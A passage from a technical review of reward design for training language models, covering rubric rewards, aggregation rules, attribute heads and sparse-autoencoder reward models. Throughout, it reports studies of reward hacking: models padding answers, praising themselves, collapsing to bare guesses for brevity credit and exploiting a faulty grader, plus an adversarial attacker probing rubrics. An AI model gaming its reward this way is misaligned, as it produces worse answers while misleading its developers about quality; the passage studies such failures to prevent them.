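| With criteria from pairs, previous model as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

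The human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points but did not raise the length-controlled rate, as one would expect if the criteria mainly rewarded extra content. New criteria drawn from pairs added up to 8.6 points to the ordinary rate and up to 3.5 to the length-controlled rate.

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that criteria drawn from pairs of responses work better than fixed requirements. The Arena-Hard results support this, as the criteria drawn from pairs lead by about two to three points. But on the length-controlled measure, the fixed requirement scored 30.3%, and the criteria that used the previous model as the control scored 30.4%. A single general requirement, which takes almost no effort to add, achieved much of the improvement that was not due to length.

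These runs made three passes through fewer than 2,000 prompts. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through about 12,500, more than ten times as much training. The experiment therefore shows that new criteria improve a short run, but it does not show whether they prevent a decline in a long one.

### Penalising what a response should avoid

A more direct way to address the imbalance is to add negative criteria, which reduce the reward when a response does something undesirable. For example, models trained on rubrics have learned to praise their own answers, and a negative criterion could penalise that. According to Yang and colleagues, the RIFL method adds the same set of negative criteria, covering known failures, to every rubric.

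Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing targeted negative criteria but did not test any themselves. The closest numerical evidence comes from the fixed requirement in the table above, which works partly like a negative criterion because a rambling response should fail it. Adding it lowered the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 2 points and raised the length-controlled score by 2.3.

A negative criterion discourages padding only if its penalty exceeds the points that padding gains. Suppose a rubric has nine presence criteria worth one point each and one criterion that penalises false statements. A padded answer meets two more presence criteria than a short one but includes a falsehood. With a one-point penalty, the padded answer still scores one point higher than the short one, but with a three-point penalty it scores one point lower.

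A yes-or-no verdict also limits the penalty, because after one false statement, a second does not lower the score further. Counting errors would fix this, but the grader would then have to find every error. That takes broad medical knowledge, and a prompt-specific rubric cannot supply what is needed to catch every possible mistake. Using negative criteria to cover a gap in the rubric can therefore make the extractor's task harder.

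### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker writes a response that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
2. A grader checks that the response really earns full marks.
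3. A quality judge, which does not have the rubric, checks that the flaw is present and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The grader confirms that the flawed response now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

One flawed response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response earns full marks until the repair adds a criterion for the city's location. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

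The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for every role except the grader. Rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the better response the higher score 70.1% of the time on average, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*.

Both parts of the attack were necessary. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws and wrote no response. It was 72.8% when the attacker wrote responses without deliberate flaws and no quality judge checked them. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria per prompt, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

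The gains were smaller in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with direct rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones. The best competing method reached 32.4%. *Chasing the Tail* rubrics were slightly ahead on the ordinary win rate but behind on the length-controlled one, so they probably encouraged longer answers.

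The same 7-billion-parameter model also improved on HealthBench-Hard, although it had not been trained on medical rubrics. Its average score rose from 28.9% to 32.2%, compared with 29.6% for direct rubrics. Its communication quality score rose by 3.6 points, and no other method raised it by more than about half a point. This is encouraging, given how far conciseness fell in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

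Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. They did not train until the proxy and gold rewards diverged, so they did not test whether repaired rubrics delay the decline. The same language model also serves as both attacker and quality judge, so a flaw it cannot recognise will stay out of the rubric.

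## How feature scores are combined

Even if a rubric covers everything that matters and the grader judges every criterion correctly, a weighted sum can give the worse answer a higher reward, because points for easy features can make up for a missing essential one. A grader that gives one overall verdict can treat that omission as decisive, but a weighted sum can do so only if the essential feature outweighs all the others combined.

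Suppose a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the patient to call an ambulance. A response that misses only this criterion scores 0.9, while one that meets it but misses two minor ones scores 0.8.

Now suppose the emergency referral and four other criteria form a group that earns its half of the reward only if all five are met. The response without the referral drops to 0.5. The other response keeps its 0.8 if both missing details are outside the group, but drops to 0.4 if one of them is inside. Joint requirements can therefore correct or spoil the ranking, depending on which criteria are grouped.

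### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the effects of using a weighted sum in medical training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, using rubrics with about 30 criteria per prompt, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or lost in other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training grader, judged both.

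Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

Most of the decline happened early. In a repeat of the experiment with regular checks, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Stopping training at a peak would have prevented little of this decline, although it would have worked in the longer rubric runs described earlier.

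The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. Both of these effects are no larger than noise, since a paraphrase with the same meaning raised the reward by 1.1. A model could therefore gain about six points by naming one more item, even if it dropped its most important recommendation.

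### Changing only the aggregation

Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and attributed it to criteria missing from the rubric. To test whether the weighted sum was a separate cause, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the scores were combined into a reward. They also tried several changes that kept the weighted sum. The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

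| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the overall score recovered nearly 40%. Shorter answers recovered almost none, and heavier weights on critical criteria did not help.

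The length test is limited because halving the length limit still left responses of 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average. When a strong KL penalty held responses to 4,100 characters, the weighted sum kept appropriateness at 49.3, although coverage rose by less than two points. Length may matter a good deal for responses shorter than those in the length test.

The missing-criteria explanation also remains plausible. In another test, the researchers kept the weighted sum but added one criterion to every rubric, for whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. They excluded this criterion from their main method because it resembles the physicians' test. Adding it to the overall score brought appropriateness to 44.1, so better aggregation and a more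 complete rubric seem to help separately.

Mild selection with the same rubrics did not cause this damage. The dataset includes sample responses, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubrics. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on these responses raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about as much coverage as the best reinforcement learning runs. This may simply be because the responses were better than Qwen3-4B's own. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, by 5.7 points.

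### ProRubric

The method that the researchers propose, ProRubric, reorganises each rubric before training:

1. A language model divides the criteria into two to five groups, which follow the stages of a consultation.
2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.
3. It adds a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
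4. Each group receives the total weight of its criteria.

During training, the grader gives one yes-or-no verdict per group, and the reward is calculated as for an ordinary rubric.

To see how this changes the incentive, suppose each criterion *j* holds independently with probability pⱼ. The expected reward then rises with the probability of criterion *i* at the rate

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (group's share of the weight) × (product of pⱼ for the other criteria in the group)

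In the ten-criterion example, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.1 to the weighted sum. In the group of five, meeting one more criterion adds 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33, to the expected reward if the other four each hold 90% of the time, and 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.03, if they each hold half the time. With grouping, the language model therefore gains most by completing a nearly finished group and little by adding isolated facts.

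The drawback is that a group the model usually fails provides little training signal for improvement, even on the essential criterion. In the editing test, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.8 points with the plain groups, compared with 2.2 with ProRubric, perhaps because many groups had already failed. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared received identical rewards, so those sets contributed nothing to training.

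Passing some groups can also compensate for failing another. One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric reduces the prompt's 32 criteria to four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). A response that fails the emergency group can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. A response also fails that group if it doesn't tell the patient not to eat or drink, so this omission loses the same 59 points as leaving out the referral.

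ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 45.8 for appropriateness, against 29.5 for the weighted sum. These scores are clearly better than the sum's, but the untrained models scored 54.1 and 62.5. The ProRubric responses still averaged 9,800 characters. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the 4-billion-parameter ProRubric model over the untrained one in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%.

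Much of ProRubric's design may be unnecessary in medicine. Variants of it scored 36.3 with partial credit allowed for a group, 34.5 with most failure clauses removed, and 36.9 with a single group. Using one overall score, without any regrouping, did as well as ProRubric. GPT-5.6-luna also rated the weighted sum worst on the physicians' criteria, but it rated the plain groups slightly above ProRubric.

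A moderate KL penalty gave a better compromise, with 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. The weighted sum with the same penalty reached only 27.9 and 27.7.

### Results outside medicine

To compare domains, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was used to judge 200 responses from each on four general criteria: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, avoiding unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

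| Domain | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The weighted sum improved writing and did much less harm in dialogue than in medicine. This may be partly because domains differ in how easily a response can earn credit by naming things. Many medical criteria give credit for a mention, while a science criterion may require a derivation. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests. However, adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward in every domain, including writing, so the researchers leave the improvement in writing unexplained.

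Users may also accept some of the loss in appropriateness. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the model trained on the weighted sum over the untrained model in 262 of 300 direct comparisons, though GPT-5.6-luna mostly chose differently. On ResearchQA, where the aim is broad coverage of a subject, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

### When an easy reward displaces a hard one

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies compensation with only two rewards. The primary reward is for what the developer mainly wants, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward is for something useful but secondary, such as keeping the answer under 200 tokens.

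In the mathematical model, the language model can choose an easy behaviour, a careful behaviour, or a third that earns nothing. The easy behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward and also earns the primary reward with probability η, which measures how compatible the two goals are. The careful behaviour earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing.

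Consider any aggregation rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. The easy behaviour then has a higher expected reward, by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (value of one reward alone − value of neither)

If the compatibility is 0.1, the success rate is 0.9 and each reward is worth one point, the easy behaviour earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 points on average. The careful behaviour gets the primary reward 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01 points, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 fewer.

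Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's average updates eventually move the model entirely to the easy behaviour, wherever it starts, provided η and ρ are below 1. If the true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the easy behaviour has a value of 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the careful behaviour. This can happen even if neither reward is flawed, because the model can earn the auxiliary reward more reliably. The proof leaves out random variation between samples and any KL penalty, and it covers one prompt at a time.

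Lowering the auxiliary weight does not reliably solve the problem. If every sampled answer to a hard question is wrong and some are short, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the lower weight. In one experiment, Li and colleagues simulated a faulty grader that gave extra credit for negative final answers. Qwen3-1.7B eventually answered almost every problem with a negative number at every auxiliary weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, but a weight of 0.1 worked with Qwen3-4B.

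### Making secondary rewards conditional

Their solution, trust-anchored gating, gives auxiliary credit only when the response has earned the primary reward:

R = R_primary × (1 + λ × R_auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer scores 0.5, and a correct short answer scores 1. In the same mathematical model, this rule moves the language model to the careful behaviour instead.

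The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a reward for brevity. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 |
| Correctness weighted 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Credit only if correct and brief | 0.219 | 9 |
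| Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 175 |

With the equally weighted sum, the model learned to write only a guess. Gating lowered pass@4 by about five points compared with training on correctness alone, but shortened responses by 44%. On programming problems with a reward for speed, the same model scored 0.595 with gating, 0.593 with correctness alone and 0.350 with the sum.

The model also ended up guessing in the row where the reward required both properties, which is a warning for methods like ProRubric. Under that rule, a correct answer of 300 tokens gets as little reward as a wrong one, so the model isn't rewarded for the long solutions that lead it to correct answers. Joint requirements suit criteria that are all essential. If a group combines an essential criterion with an optional one, failing the optional one can remove the reward for meeting the essential one.

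Gating requires the developer to know which reward is primary. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the model least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. In every setting they tested, that reward was correctness. They warn that a reward that moves the model little is not necessarily the right one. Separate training runs would also be impractical for a rubric with 30 criteria that change with every prompt.

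A rubric writer can label the essential criteria instead. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward drops to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of dependencies between criteria, so that a response that misses an earlier step cannot receive full credit for a later one.

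These rules make grading errors more serious. A program can check a mathematics answer almost perfectly, but a grader may accept "see someone if you are worried" as an emergency referral. With a gate, that mistake lets the response earn all the other points that the gate should have withheld.

### Putting features on the same scale

A feature can also have more influence on a sum just because its scores vary more. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

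MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group of responses before adding them. With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was in English but scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO model's translations better than the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO.

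Putting rewards on a common scale does not make them equally easy to earn. In the later brevity experiment by Li and colleagues, MO-GRPO scored 0.217, about the same as the equal sum, and its responses also shrank to nine tokens. If none of the sampled answers is correct, the correctness reward does not vary, so brevity alone determines the advantages. In a test with three rewards, randomly dropping rewards during training did not prevent the collapse either.

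Equal influence can make rankings worse. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied graders that score each criterion as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If three equally weighted criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10, a response that meets only the first will usually outscore one that meets only the other two.

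Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain. With Mistral-7B as the grader, this lowered the share of response groups in completely correct order from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. A small gain often means that the grader barely distinguishes responses that meet the criterion from those that don't, and dividing by it magnifies the noise. Their alternative limits how much any one criterion can add to the score difference between two responses.

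In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead change the weights during training. They rewarded mathematics answers for accuracy, format and length. Under equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format earns the same as a wrong answer in the right format. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

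Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5% over the course of training with fixed weights. Yuan and colleagues then tried adaptive weights, raising the weight of any reward that was low, unstable or no longer improving. Accuracy reached 60.7%, but only 70% of answers had the right format, compared with 94% with fixed weights. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, both methods raised accuracy, from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed weights and to 18.6% with adaptive weights.

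### Adding up verdicts or asking for one

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with what they call implicit aggregation, in which the grader gives one rating for the whole rubric. Explicit aggregation takes a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the rubric's items. The first version of their paper compares the two methods on rubrics from two language models and reports the results as percentages.

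| Rubric writer | HealthBench, explicit | HealthBench, implicit | GPQA-Diamond, explicit | GPQA-Diamond, implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 25.6 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 36.6 |

Implicit aggregation did better in all four comparisons, although the GPQA-Diamond scores have standard deviations of two to five points. A rating without a rubric led to 24.9% on HealthBench, so the o3-mini rubrics barely helped when the reward was a sum.

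Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a grader can adjust the balance between criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. A grader may also cope better with badly worded criteria. Pitfall criteria make up 13% of the criteria in the medical dataset. According to the paper, they describe good behaviour, so meeting them adds to the reward. But the pitfall in its printed example about sodium bicarbonate begins "Does not mention the risks", so if the program added credit for meeting it, the program rewarded an omission. A grader reading the whole rubric would probably understand what the writer meant.

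If one overall rating from a grader that has read all the criteria can outperform the sum of separate scores on them, much of the benefit of named features may come from telling the grader what to look for. The 14 fitted weights in compositional preference models show how much each feature contributed to a reward. An overall rating moves the aggregation back inside a neural network, so a developer cannot check whether the grader treated a missing referral as decisive or overlooked it.

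*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes a related argument for judging one criterion at a time. According to its informal analysis, a single verdict over K equally weighted criteria reduces the training signal for each criterion by a factor of about K², or 100 for ten criteria. The verdict also does not show which criterion decided it. In the science results of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with an average of 7.5 for ProRubric, which suggests that an overall score can work poorly for demanding criteria.

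The choice of aggregation rule seems to matter much less when nobody is training on the reward. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined. Neither a different weighting nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved evaluation. But optimisation can make good features stop occurring together, as it did with brevity and correctness, so a developer needs to test a rule on the responses that training against it produces.

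## Structure inside the network: attribute heads, concept layers and sparse features

A developer can also build features into the reward network, so that one pass produces both the feature scores and the reward. This removes the need for a separate grader, but training on preferences can change what a named score measures.

### A separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads on the same internal state, one for quality and one for length. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores. Training also minimises an extra term:

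|correlation of the quality score with length| − correlation of the length score with length

The lowest possible value is −1, which requires the length score to be perfectly correlated with the number of tokens and the quality score to be uncorrelated with that number. The length head can then account for annotators' tendency to choose longer responses, so the quality head doesn't have to. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head.

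This reduces accuracy somewhat if better answers really tend to be longer. If true quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length, the best score that is uncorrelated with length has a correlation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, with true quality. If true quality has a correlation of 0.6 with length, the score's correlation with true quality falls to 0.8.

A person can interpret the length score, but the quality score is still a single opaque number. Chen and colleagues tested ODIN under reinforcement learning. They trained language models with many different settings and compared their win scores at equal response lengths, so that a model could not score higher just by writing more. Models trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. They also scored higher than models trained with a fixed penalty for each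 token.

Chen and colleagues note that the relationship between reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement learning, because the language model's responses change. This also limits ODIN, whose training removes the correlation between the two only on the responses in the preference data.

### Many attributes with learned weights

ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, scores 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Its developers built it in three steps:

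1. They took an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preferences, froze it, and fitted a linear layer to predict attribute ratings from eight datasets.
2. Most attribute scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. They chose the multiple that removed the rank correlation on a reference dataset.
3. They trained a small gating network that reads the prompt and returns a weight for each attribute. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1.

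The gating network can give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a mathematics problem, which fixed weights cannot do. A developer can read both the scores and the weights for any response.

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an end-to-end model built on the same starting network. The largest gains were on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). However, ArmoRM also learned from about 585,000 rated examples and a million preference pairs, so the extra data may explain much of the improvement.

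Wang and colleagues argue that readable attributes help prevent reward hacking, because a developer could see if a high score came mostly from length. They did not optimise a language model against ArmoRM to test this. Viswanathan and colleagues later used ArmoRM to choose response pairs for training, and it did worse than the scalar Skywork model on both tests of general requests.

### SMORM: training on attributes without scoring by them

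SMORM, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, also has attribute heads, but the reward does not have to pass through them. One head gives an overall score and the others predict attributes. All of them read the same internal state f, and the network trains on both tasks at once:

loss = −log σ(w · f(preferred) − w · f(rejected)) + ‖V f(rated response) − ratings‖²

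Here w holds the weights of the overall head, and V holds the weights of the attribute heads. The loss averages the left-hand term over preference pairs and the right-hand term over rated responses. After training, a developer can use the overall head alone, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two.

To test this out of distribution, Zhang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the 80,000 preference pairs in the Skywork dataset and on human attribute ratings from HelpSteer2. They kept only the rated responses that were also in the Skywork data, so the ratings added new labels but no new text. They then optimised a language model on prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback, using PPO and best-of-n sampling up to n = 405. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

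| Reward model | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRM, which also trains on text prediction | Rose | Fell |
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Separate overall and attribute models, averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but less than with the overall model alone |
| SMORM, overall head only | Rose more than all of the above | Rose more than all of the above |
| SMORM, both kinds of head | About the same as the overall head | About the same as the overall head |

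The averaged pair of models beat GRM and ODIN in both tests. But under best-of-n, the pair did worse than its overall model, an ordinary scalar reward model. So that model must also have beaten GRM and ODIN under best-of-n, even though those two were designed to resist reward hacking.

The weak attribute model limited the averaged pair's performance. After training on two datasets, attribute-only models of this size scored 50.6 and 55.8 on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50. Joint training raised these scores to 63.6 and 65.4, because the preference pairs also improved the internal state that the attribute heads use as input.

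The failures may be specific to small reward models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 7-billion-parameter reward models, neither the standard model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking, though SMORM still reached higher gold scores.

### What the SMORM theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for why the overall head does well alone. If s is the overall score and m is the mean of the predicted attribute scores, they prove that every prompt and response satisfies

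m ≥ c · s − ε

for some constants c and ε, neither of them negative. A high overall score would then guarantee a minimum attribute score. The proof assumes that the internal states are bounded, that the training data vary enough to determine the weights, and that both kinds of head have reached their best fit. It also assumes that the attribute ratings, added together, are not negatively correlated with the overall score. Zhang and colleagues defend this positive-correlation assumption by noting that annotators usually rate the preferred response higher overall.

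That is reasonable for ordinary training data, but the guarantee is weak. The internal states are bounded, so both scores have a limited range, and a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two linear heads, even if they were never trained together. The theorem is useful only if ε is small, which it does not show.

Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 2. A response with an overall score of 4 is then guaranteed an attribute score of at least 0, and a response with an overall score of 6 is guaranteed at least 1. But the first could have an attribute score of 3 and the second a score of 1, so the response with the higher overall score may have worse attributes. Also, m is only the network's estimate of the attributes, and an optimised language model may learn to exploit errors in that estimate.

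The experiments are better evidence. The table shows RewardBench averages for the overall head, using the best of four versions of GRM for comparison.

| Reward model size and preference pairs | Standard | Best GRM | SMORM, overall head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| 2B, 40,000 pairs | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| 7B, 400,000 pairs | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 7B, 40,000 pairs | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 |

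In these runs, the attribute ratings came with additional responses, which could account for some of the gain. A smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model used preference pairs and attribute ratings from the same dataset, UltraFeedback, and accuracy still rose from 52.9 to 56.4.

These results suggest that attribute labels can help by shaping the network's internal state, without restricting the final score to those attributes. When accuracy and length rise together in the preference pairs, accuracy ratings provide a separate training signal for encoding accuracy. The overall head can still learn qualities that nobody rated, such as gentleness towards a frightened patient.

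The drawback is that nobody can tell why a response scored well. A developer can use the attribute scores as a diagnostic, but the reward doesn't have to be consistent with them.

Joint training also seems to reduce the number of attribute labels needed. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM with an added gating network like ArmoRM's matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on the four main RewardBench categories, using 20,000 rated examples where ArmoRM had used 585,000.

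### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from its input, then calculates its answer from those predictions alone. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to reward models. Its network predicts ten concepts, such as truthfulness, safety and readability, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The network learns jointly from labels showing which response is better overall and labels from GPT-4o showing which is better on each concept.

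Labelling every pair on ten concepts is expensive, so the researchers tested ways of choosing which labels to request. The best method requests labels on which plausible versions of the model disagree. If half of the versions give response A a 90% chance of being more readable and the other half give it 10%, the label provides about 0.53 bits of information about the model. If they all give it 50%, the label provides none, because their predictions are the same.

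Over five runs, this method improved concept accuracy faster than choosing labels at random. Accuracy at predicting overall preferences stayed about the same. The researchers did not report an end-to-end baseline or optimise a language model against the reward, so the study does not show whether the bottleneck makes a reward model more robust.

A known problem with concept bottlenecks is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name does not cover. The preference loss encourages leakage whenever the extra information helps to predict people's choices. Suppose the network adds 0.1 to the readability score of any response with bullet points. This rarely changes which of two responses has the higher readability score, so concept accuracy hardly falls. But if readability has a weight of 3, bullet points add 0.3 to the reward, which raises the predicted probability that people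 prefer the bulleted response from 50% to 57% when the two responses would otherwise score equally.

Leakage can therefore let through the shortcuts that a bottleneck is supposed to block, while a developer who reads the scores sees only a slightly higher rating for readability. Leakage could explain why preference accuracy stayed stable in Laguna and colleagues' experiment, since leaked information can predict choices even when the concept scores are poor. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that the ten concepts overlap so much that improving their scores adds little.

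Go and colleagues avoided this kind of leakage by leaving their prompted extractor unchanged and fitting only the weights. ArmoRM partly avoids it, because its attribute layer was trained only on ratings, but the frozen network underneath had already been trained on preferences. Laguna and colleagues also object that ArmoRM's developers never checked the accuracy of the individual attribute scores.

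Some leakage may be useful, because it can supply qualities missing from the concept list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) consider this more favourable view for concept-based models in general. In a reward model, however, leakage that lets the reward reflect gentleness can also let it reflect the use of bullet points.

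### Sparse features

A developer can look for features the network already has instead of choosing names in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal state of the first as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Developers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable idea, which a person or a language model can name by reading the texts that activate it.

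SARM, described by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, places a sparse autoencoder halfway up a language model and discards the layers above it. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into about 65,000 features, of which 192 can be active at once. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features at the last token of the response. The researchers trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text and froze it, then trained the weights in that sum and the layers below the autoencoder on 80,000 preference pairs.

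The table compares versions of SARM with other reward models on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on all tokens instead of sentence endings | 4.3 billion | 71.5 |
| SARM with a random layer in place of the autoencoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| Skywork, an end-to-end scalar model from 2024 | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
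| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |

A sparse, partly readable layer therefore does not have to reduce accuracy. The comparison with the random layer suggests that the autoencoder's features are useful, but a fairer end-to-end control would put an ordinary scalar head on the same shortened network. The later Skywork model, trained on curated data, scored 84.1, so better data can matter much more than the choice of layer.

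Zhang and colleagues also adjusted a single safety-related feature by hand. Multiplying its weight raised rewards for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed them for other responses. Such adjustments could help a developer repair a known fault. They did not optimise a language model against SARM, so the reward model's resistance to reward hacking is untested.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders and is designed to work with little data. It selects 256 features that are active much more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and measures how far a language model's internal state points in each feature's direction. A small network turns these measurements into a reward. The language model stays frozen, so only about 130,000 parameters need training, compared with 39 million or more for the baselines.

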